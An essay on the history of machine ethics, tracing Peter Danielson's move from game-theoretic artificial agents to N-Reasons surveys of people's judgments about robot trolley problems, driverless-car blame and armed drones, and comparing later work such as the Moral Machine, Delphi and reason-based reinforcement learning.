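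Danielson could not have accepted such a method in 1992, because it starts from moral judgments. The Andersons do not appear to have built on his work. They credit Ross and Rawls, and Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose principles of biomedical ethics supplied the three duties. Michael Anderson recalls that when he and Susan Anderson conceived the program at the turn of the century, most people still considered the idea science fiction. Their 2011 collection does include a chapter by Danielson. MedEthEx also learned its principle as logical rules like those in a Prolog program, but AI researchers used such rules so widely that the similarity is not evidence of influence.

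### Danielson's review of *Moral Machines*

Danielson reviewed Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2009. He called its general framework excellent, partly because it did not require a moral machine to be conscious, only to monitor its behavior for harms it might cause and duties it might neglect. He cited three of his own publications in the review but not *Artificial Morality*, which suggests he was not presenting himself as the field's founder.

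Danielson thought Wallach and Allen had given up on top-down design too soon when they concluded that ethical theories are unworkable for decisions in real time. He pointed to a program by the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, who had started from trolley problems. In the standard case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Research suggested that people of very different backgrounds largely agree about such cases, and that their judgments fit the principle of double effect, which can permit harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote this principle as a logic program that can explain its choices in terms people understand. Danielson had written his own players in Prolog, so it is not surprising that he liked this approach.

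Danielson's ethical criticisms began with the word "(ro)bots", which Wallach and Allen used for both robots and software agents. Their case for moral machines was most urgent where machines act too fast for anyone to intervene, as power plant controls did in the American blackout of 2003. People do have time to oversee software that collects personal data from the web, and Danielson saw no excuse for companies that use it without human oversight. A story told by Allen and colleagues supports him. After Allen drove from Texas to California, a computer flagged his credit card because he was so far from home, and an employee removed the flag when he phoned the company.

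The distinction also gave Danielson a reply to the warning about virtual evolution. The warning matters less for agents that will never leave the virtual world. He expected software that respects privacy to be easier to build than a robot that does, because tagging data records and logging who opens them is easier than keeping track of physical things. This argument supports software agents in general more than it supports his tournaments, because the tournaments are far simpler than the web as well as the physical world.

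Danielson also objected to defining artificial moral agents by their independence from direct human oversight. He thought this biased the field toward autonomous machines when there might be safer ways to do the job. Allen and colleagues had asked in 2006 whether driverless trains might be among the first machines to face trolley problems. Danielson observed that an elevator is in effect a robot train with no trolley problems, because its enclosed vertical track keeps people out of the way. Surgical robots can work under the strict ethics of medicine because a surgeon controls them closely. He allowed that weapons might be a special case. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that human oversight would be impossible if a few soldiers directed large numbers of robots, as military planners intended. Sparrow doubted that moral machines would be ready in time and called for a ban.

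Wallach and Allen later took a similar criticism seriously, but they credit it to Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology. According to their conversation for the Carnegie Council, she asked why they focused on autonomy at all, when people and machines work together and people usually set the machines' roles. Allen said this was the one objection their book had not really dealt with. Both have since worked more on how people and machines can collaborate.

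Danielson's last criticism was that Wallach and Allen used humans as the model for machine ethics. They wanted machines to follow what we know about human ethics, including the role of emotion. Danielson answered that we know very little about how to construct human ethics, and that robots offered a chance to study and build moralities that are explicitly not human. A machine with one job may need only a few rules. For example, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who designed software to govern lethal military robots, could bypass disputes about ethical theory by using the agreed international rules of war.

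A robot may also need different rules from a person's. Human ethics treats moral agents as equals, but robots are expendable. A robot cannot plead self-defense, as a soldier can, after threatening or killing a non-combatant. Danielson suggested that dogs would be a more useful guide for the foreseeable future. We trust them to follow some rules under some temptations, and their owners remain responsible for them.

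He added that the right design depends on who is responsible for what. In 2009, data recorders were increasingly common in trucks but rare in private cars. A company that owns trucks may want evidence of how its drivers behave, but a private owner has little reason to install a device whose data could be used against them in court. Engineers therefore need to know who will own the vehicle and who will answer for an accident before they can decide what a good recorder should do.

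The Andersons also reject human behavior as a model, but for a different reason. Susan Anderson thinks people fall short of the right standard and machines can do better, whereas Danielson thought machines might need a different standard. In practice, her view is much like Danielson's proposal, since she expects autonomous systems to work in particular domains for the foreseeable future, each with a limited number of duties.

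The main weakness of a limited morality is that it depends on the world staying within its limits. Allen and colleagues had already described a "bounded morality", in which a system behaves inoffensively as long as its designers have foreseen the kinds of situation it meets. Allen notes that Arkin could treat the rules of war as fixed only because he considered robots on a well-defined battlefield, fighting enemies they could identify. Danielson would presumably respond by controlling the setting as well, as builders do with elevators. This is sensible for a train or a surgical robot but less useful for a system such as Delphi, because people can type whatever they like into it.

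### Later work with games

Some researchers in machine ethics went on using game theory. Pereira worked on programs that reason about a single agent's moral choices, and he also used evolutionary game theory to study how norms emerge in populations of very simple agents. The second project resembles Danielson's, but evolutionary game theory already had a large literature, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Pereira got the idea from him. In a 2025 thesis, Stenseke argues for building moral machines bottom-up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will take part. Like Danielson, Stenseke thinks that computation can teach us something about morality itself, but a machine that has to fit into human practices has less room for a morality of its own.

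Leben's *Ethics for Robots* may be the work closest in spirit to the 1992 book. Leben argues that we should judge the ethics of a self-driving car or a rescue drone by how well it solves the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms. He thinks engineers should work on that problem directly instead of simulating the psychology that evolved to solve it. Danielson could have agreed with all of this, but Leben then turns to Rawls and arrives at the maximin principle, which favors the option that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible.

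In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a maximin player that can see what the other will do behaves like Gauthier's conditional cooperator. If the other cooperates, it cooperates, because the worse-off player then gets 2 points instead of 0. If the other defects, it defects, because both players then get 1 point, while cooperating would leave the worse-off player with 0. It therefore never exploits a naive player. Leben's principle avoids the moral monster by building in a concern for the worst-off, but Danielson's selfish agents would have needed a reason to adopt that concern.

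*Learning Machine Morality* (2023) places methods of making machines moral on a continuum from fully hard-coded to fully learned and, like Wallach and Allen, recommends combining the two. In one of its case studies, learning agents play social dilemma games and receive moral rewards on top of their ordinary payoffs. Their behavior depends heavily on which reward they receive. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a large enough reward for the other player's points turns an agent into the unconditional cooperator, which came last in the tournament. An agent rewarded only for its own points, but penalized by more than one point whenever it defects against a cooperator, becomes a conditional cooperator.

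## Danielson's turn to collecting human judgments

In the early 2000s Danielson began putting moral questions to people instead of writing programs to play games. In *Prototyping N-Reasons*, his chapter in the Andersons' collection, Danielson (2011) described his 1992 players as an extreme case, very simple agents in simple games. He had found ethics "surprisingly complex" even there, and the agents he later evolved had strategies that were new to the literature on rational choice. He also quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1989 that nobody had made a compelling system of ethics computable for real moral problems. Danielson left that task to the other contributors and turned to machines that advise people on ethical decisions.

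Another drawback of games, Danielson, Mesoudi and Stanev (2008) argued in *NERD and Norms*, is that surveys can present more realistic ethical decisions. This concedes something to the critics who thought Danielson's games left out too much. His job had also changed. Danielson (2016), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists a chair in applied ethics from 2001 and the directorship of his university's Centre for Applied Ethics from 2002, and Genome Canada, a funder of genetics research, later paid for part of the survey work. He may therefore have turned to surveys without thinking the games had failed, and he kept publishing about them for several years.

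### The first surveys

NERD, short for Norms Evolving in Response to Dilemmas, was the name of both a research team and its web surveys. Danielson co-wrote *A Web-based Instrument to Model Social Norms* (Ahmad, Bailey and colleagues, 2006), which describes the first survey, put online in July 2004. Its 12 questions followed the history of beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, in Cyprus, where new technology had turned a neglected disease into the target of a national screening program. Participants first decided whether a government should fund research into a treatment. Later questions covered screening before marriage, abortion and the genetic testing of embryos. Participants could not go back and change their answers.

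Participants could consult five fictional advisers on each question. "Dr. Getwell" explained the medicine, "Rt. Hon. Funds" the public policy and "Prof. Considerate" the ethical and religious views, while one advocate argued for Yes and another for No. "Strong Yes" was the most common answer to seven of the nine questions that used the standard scale, and the No advocate had the most visitors on five of those seven. Ahmad and colleagues took this as a sign that people looked up the opposing view before giving a firm answer.

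The survey cost about $8,000, an eighth of what the other methods in the same project cost, but it was a poor guide to public opinion. Only 408 of 1,042 visitors agreed to let the team keep their answers, and 308 of the 329 who reported their education had been to college or university. Ahmad and colleagues replied, fairly, that telephone polls also depend on who agrees to take part, since 78% of people refused one-off telephone surveys in 2002. But they were wrong to suggest that a large sample offsets the bias, because it reduces random error without making the sample less skewed towards graduates.

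An experiment within the survey provided stronger evidence because the team randomly assigned participants to its two halves. One half saw how earlier participants had answered and which advisers they had consulted, while the other half saw neither. The overall pattern of answers was the same in both, although the team had expected a bigger effect. But people who saw the feedback gave more "Strong Yes" answers and fewer "Weak Yes" and "Neutral" ones. Those who did not see it consulted the advisers more often and for longer, and wrote more comments. The feedback apparently made people a little more extreme and less inclined to look into the question.

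The story may also have influenced participants. Each question began with what the government had decided about the last one, and the most popular answer was nearly always close to the government's choice. The exception was screening before marriage, which 62% strongly opposed. Participants learned of each decision only after answering, so it could not have swayed that answer directly, but a run of approvals may have led them to expect another. Ahmad and colleagues planned to rerun the survey with a government that made the opposite decisions. They accepted that no question is neutral, and argued that framing effects support their hypothesis that moral norms are social. This may be good psychology, but it makes the answers harder to use as guidance, since a different script might have produced different ones.

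### How N-Reasons works

The advisers contributed to the framing problem because the team chose what advice they gave. The team had expected that requiring people to give reasons would drive some of them away, but found by chance that it didn't. Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos (2011) explain in *Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics* that the participants' own reasons could therefore replace expert advice. This led to N-Reasons, an online survey platform that requires a reason for every answer.

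A participant in its Robot Ethics Survey reads a short description of a machine and then a question, such as whether remote-controlled Predator aircraft should carry lethal weapons in combat. The participant chooses Yes, Neutral or No and must support the choice by writing a reason or adopting one or more written by others. Each participant has one vote, which the platform divides equally if they adopt several reasons. The reasons appear in order of popularity with their vote counts, so later participants see how earlier ones voted.

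Danielson kept the groups small, with 53 people on average, so that a typical participant had four to six ranked reasons to read instead of 20 to 40 comments in no particular order. Participants add new reasons quickly at first, then less often, until nearly everyone adopts an existing one. Moon and colleagues caution that although the later participants have found a reason they can accept, the group may still have missed some good ones.

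The results are a count of the answers and a short list of reasons with the number of votes for each. On the Predator question, 53% of 300 participants said No, 35% Yes and 12% Neutral. A third of the No votes went to the worry that operators far from the fighting would feel the consequences less and decide too quickly, and 22% to the view that killing is wrong. Better training or controls might satisfy people who worry about distance, but would not satisfy those who object to killing.

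In 2010 Danielson claimed that decisions made on N-Reasons were better than those from the earlier surveys in three ways. They are social decisions supported by reasons. They rest on weaker premises, because the survey needs no outside experts to start. And the platform supports experiments, so its designers can learn how to improve it. This last point is only a reason to expect better decisions later.

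Danielson's aim was reflective equilibrium, which the Andersons had also invoked for MedEthEx. They had relied on ethicists' answers, while he relied on those of whoever took part. In his version, each person chooses in light of everyone else's choices and reasons. People in a large group can't read all of these, so the ranking is meant to make the process feasible. It works better for late participants, since early ones answer before most of the reasons have been given.

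There is some evidence that people don't simply adopt whatever is at the top of the page. More than 400 people took the Robot Ethics Survey in five separate groups, and the groups reached similar decisions for similar reasons. If only an early lead mattered, the groups should have diverged. Danielson (2012), in *Experimental Platform for Improving Virtual and Face-to-Face Ethical Decision-Making*, proposed testing this more directly by giving new classes of students reasons that had done well or badly elsewhere and seeing how those reasons fared.

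### Judgments about robot drivers

One question in the Robot Ethics Survey posed the standard trolley problem with a robot in control of the train, which could not stop in time. Danielson's team had played this question down in earlier papers because so many respondents seemed to be protesting against it. Danielson (2015) went back to the respondents' reasons and added two further experiments.

The participants were 500 people recruited online between 2009 and 2011 and 388 students in 13 university classes between 2011 and 2015. Of the roughly 830 who answered the question, 37% said the robot should divert the train and 37% chose Neutral. In a study by the legal scholar John Mikhail, 90% approved of a human bystander diverting the trolley. The Neutral option may account for part of the gap, but even among those who took a side, only 59% said Yes.

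Many participants refused to accept the dilemma. In one class of 22, 18.4 votes went to a single Neutral reason, that whoever ran such a dangerous facility was to blame and that the robot should stop the train. Others voted No because a competent engineer would have designed a train that could stop. Such answers show little about whether people think it right to sacrifice one person for five.

Other participants blamed the people on the tracks but disagreed about what the robot should do. One reason against diverting the train, which received 33.8 votes in a group of 90, was that the five deserved to die for walking there and the one person was innocent. A reason for minimizing the deaths, which received 27.8 votes in a group of 66, was that all six had been foolish.

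People might blame victims whether or not a robot is involved, so Danielson compared the results with a survey by Erik Thulin, a student in his group. Thulin had given the standard human version to 73 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Wishful thinking appeared again, with 36 of them saying that the bystander should throw the switch and could also shout a warning to the person on the side track, but nobody blamed the victims. Danielson treated this comparison as his most tentative result because the two surveys had different participants and surrounding questions. The comparison is also weak because participants adopt reasons that are already on the page, which makes a group of 73 closer to one observation than to 73. Perhaps nobody happened to write a reason that blamed the victims, so there was none for others to adopt.

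In the last experiment, 92 students in five classes considered who, if anyone, was responsible after a driverless car accidentally killed a child. A Yes vote meant that some human was responsible.

| Class | Yes | Neutral | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 15.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| E | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **38** | **24.5** | **29.5** |

All 21 students in class A adopted the same reason, which blamed the parents, the child or possibly the car's maker. In class E, 16 of the 20 blamed the parents or guardians. But everyone in class D voted No, and most gave the reason that nothing could have prevented the death. Danielson wrote that most participants found some human to blame, yet only 41% of the votes were for Yes. He warned against reading too much into such small and variable groups. Still, two unanimous classes with opposite answers look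 a lot like herding, which the earlier results had seemed to rule out.

Later experiments on rescue robots, with thousands of participants, give better evidence that fault matters. People judged a robot more favorably for saving one innocent accident victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally at fault, people judged the robot more favorably for saving the two.

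Danielson's results led him to warn about the principle that a human must always be responsible for a decision to kill. About half of each of three groups had rejected autonomous armed aircraft for reasons of this kind. The principle is meant to keep such machines out of use, but he feared that if they are deployed anyway, people may hold whoever is nearby responsible, including the victims. This remains a conjecture, because his data do not show that the people who held the principle also held those nearby responsible, but it is relevant to anyone writing rules about responsibility for machines.

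### Machines that learn from judgments

*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) describes two general ways to build machines that make moral decisions: extending game theory and learning from human judgments. Danielson had tried the game-theoretic approach in 1992. His later surveys collected human judgments, as the second approach requires, but he did not train a machine on them.

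Conitzer and colleagues extend game theory differently, as in their discussion of the trust game. One player has $100 and may give up any part of it. The experimenter triples that amount and passes it to a second player, who may return some. If both care only about their own money, the second returns nothing, so the first gives nothing. But real people usually give in both roles. One solution Conitzer and colleagues discuss is to change the second player's preferences so that he wants the first to get back at least what she gave. This explains why betrayal is wrong more naturally than Danielson's model of selfish players did, but like Leben's principle, it assumes a moral concern instead of justifying it.

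For the learning approach, they propose describing each dilemma by its morally relevant features, such as how many people will die and who was at fault. People then judge what to do, and a program learns to predict their judgments in new cases. Combining many people's views might even produce better judgments than any one person would make, since individual mistakes could cancel out, but mistakes that many people share would remain. Many of Danielson's participants voted No or Neutral because they thought the train could stop. A program trained only on their votes would reproduce a reluctance to divert trains that the participants might not have had if they had accepted the facts.

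Most large projects have nevertheless kept only the verdicts. The Moral Machine, an online survey that MIT researchers launched in 2016, had visitors choose whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes failed. It collected about 40 million choices but not the reasons for them. Delphi, which learned from people's judgments, also gave verdicts without arguments. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?*, the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked Delphi whether he should kill one person to save 100 others, and the answer was yes. When he changed the number to 101, the answer was no. Without reasons to inspect, it is hard to tell what the model had learned in training.

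A more recent project, Dargasz's *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), focuses on reasons. A simulated delivery robot has to cross a narrow bridge where people may be standing, and some people fall into the water and will drown unless the robot rescues them. At first the robot may ignore them. A "moral judge" then gives it feedback that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds a rule that when someone is in the water, it is obligated to attempt a rescue. The judge's feedback can also teach the robot which obligation comes first when it cannot meet both, for example when it could reach a drowning person only by pushing someone else off the bridge.

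The rules show why the robot acts as it does, and they apply to new situations with the same morally relevant facts. In the prototype, however, the judge is a program that stands in for the people who would eventually give the feedback. A survey like N-Reasons could supply some of that feedback, because its participants say which facts they think matter. Somebody would still have to turn their sentences into rules and choose between conflicting reasons.

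These similarities are weak evidence that Danielson influenced anyone. Conitzer and colleagues refer to Wallach and Allen and to the Andersons, but not to him. Dargasz takes the formal account of reasons from the philosopher John Horty. Danielson himself drew on online trolley surveys that predated N-Reasons, so the designers of the Moral Machine did not need his example. PhilArchive, whose index covers only part of the literature, lists three citations of his 2010 paper on N-Reasons and one of a 2011 article on the Robot Ethics Survey.

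### From what people judge to what is right

A more basic objection applies even if the reasons are kept. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that facts about what people do or think cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do, a problem known as the gap between "is" and "ought". Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racist remarks. The premise that machines ought to have our values would bridge the gap, but a survey of those values can't justify it. Asking only experts doesn't help either, since studies have found that irrelevant factors sway professional ethicists too.

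Kim and colleagues make the same point about norms that evolve, so Danielson did not escape the problem by moving from games to surveys. He partly accepts the point, denying that his results give "normative support" to blaming victims and calling the tendency perverse. He makes that moral judgment from outside the survey, much as Gauthier judged the reciprocal cooperator from outside the game.

Danielson has a better defense in the procedure of N-Reasons, which is meant to let people decide after considering one another's reasons. It does not treat an answer as right because it is popular, and an adviser built this way leaves the final decision to a person. This defense still needs a moral premise about how groups ought to make decisions, but that premise is much easier to accept than the claim that the majority is right. The defense also depends on people weighing the reasons they read,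 and the feedback experiment and the unanimous classes suggest that they often don't.

Kim and colleagues would take the principles from ethical theory and use observation only to check whether the facts satisfy them. They propose principles of generalization, utility and autonomy, which people would have to accept before relying on the results, whereas Danielson had wanted to start from weaker premises. Surveys like his would still be useful under their approach. For instance, anyone deciding where to run an automated train would need to know that many people expect it to be able to stop.
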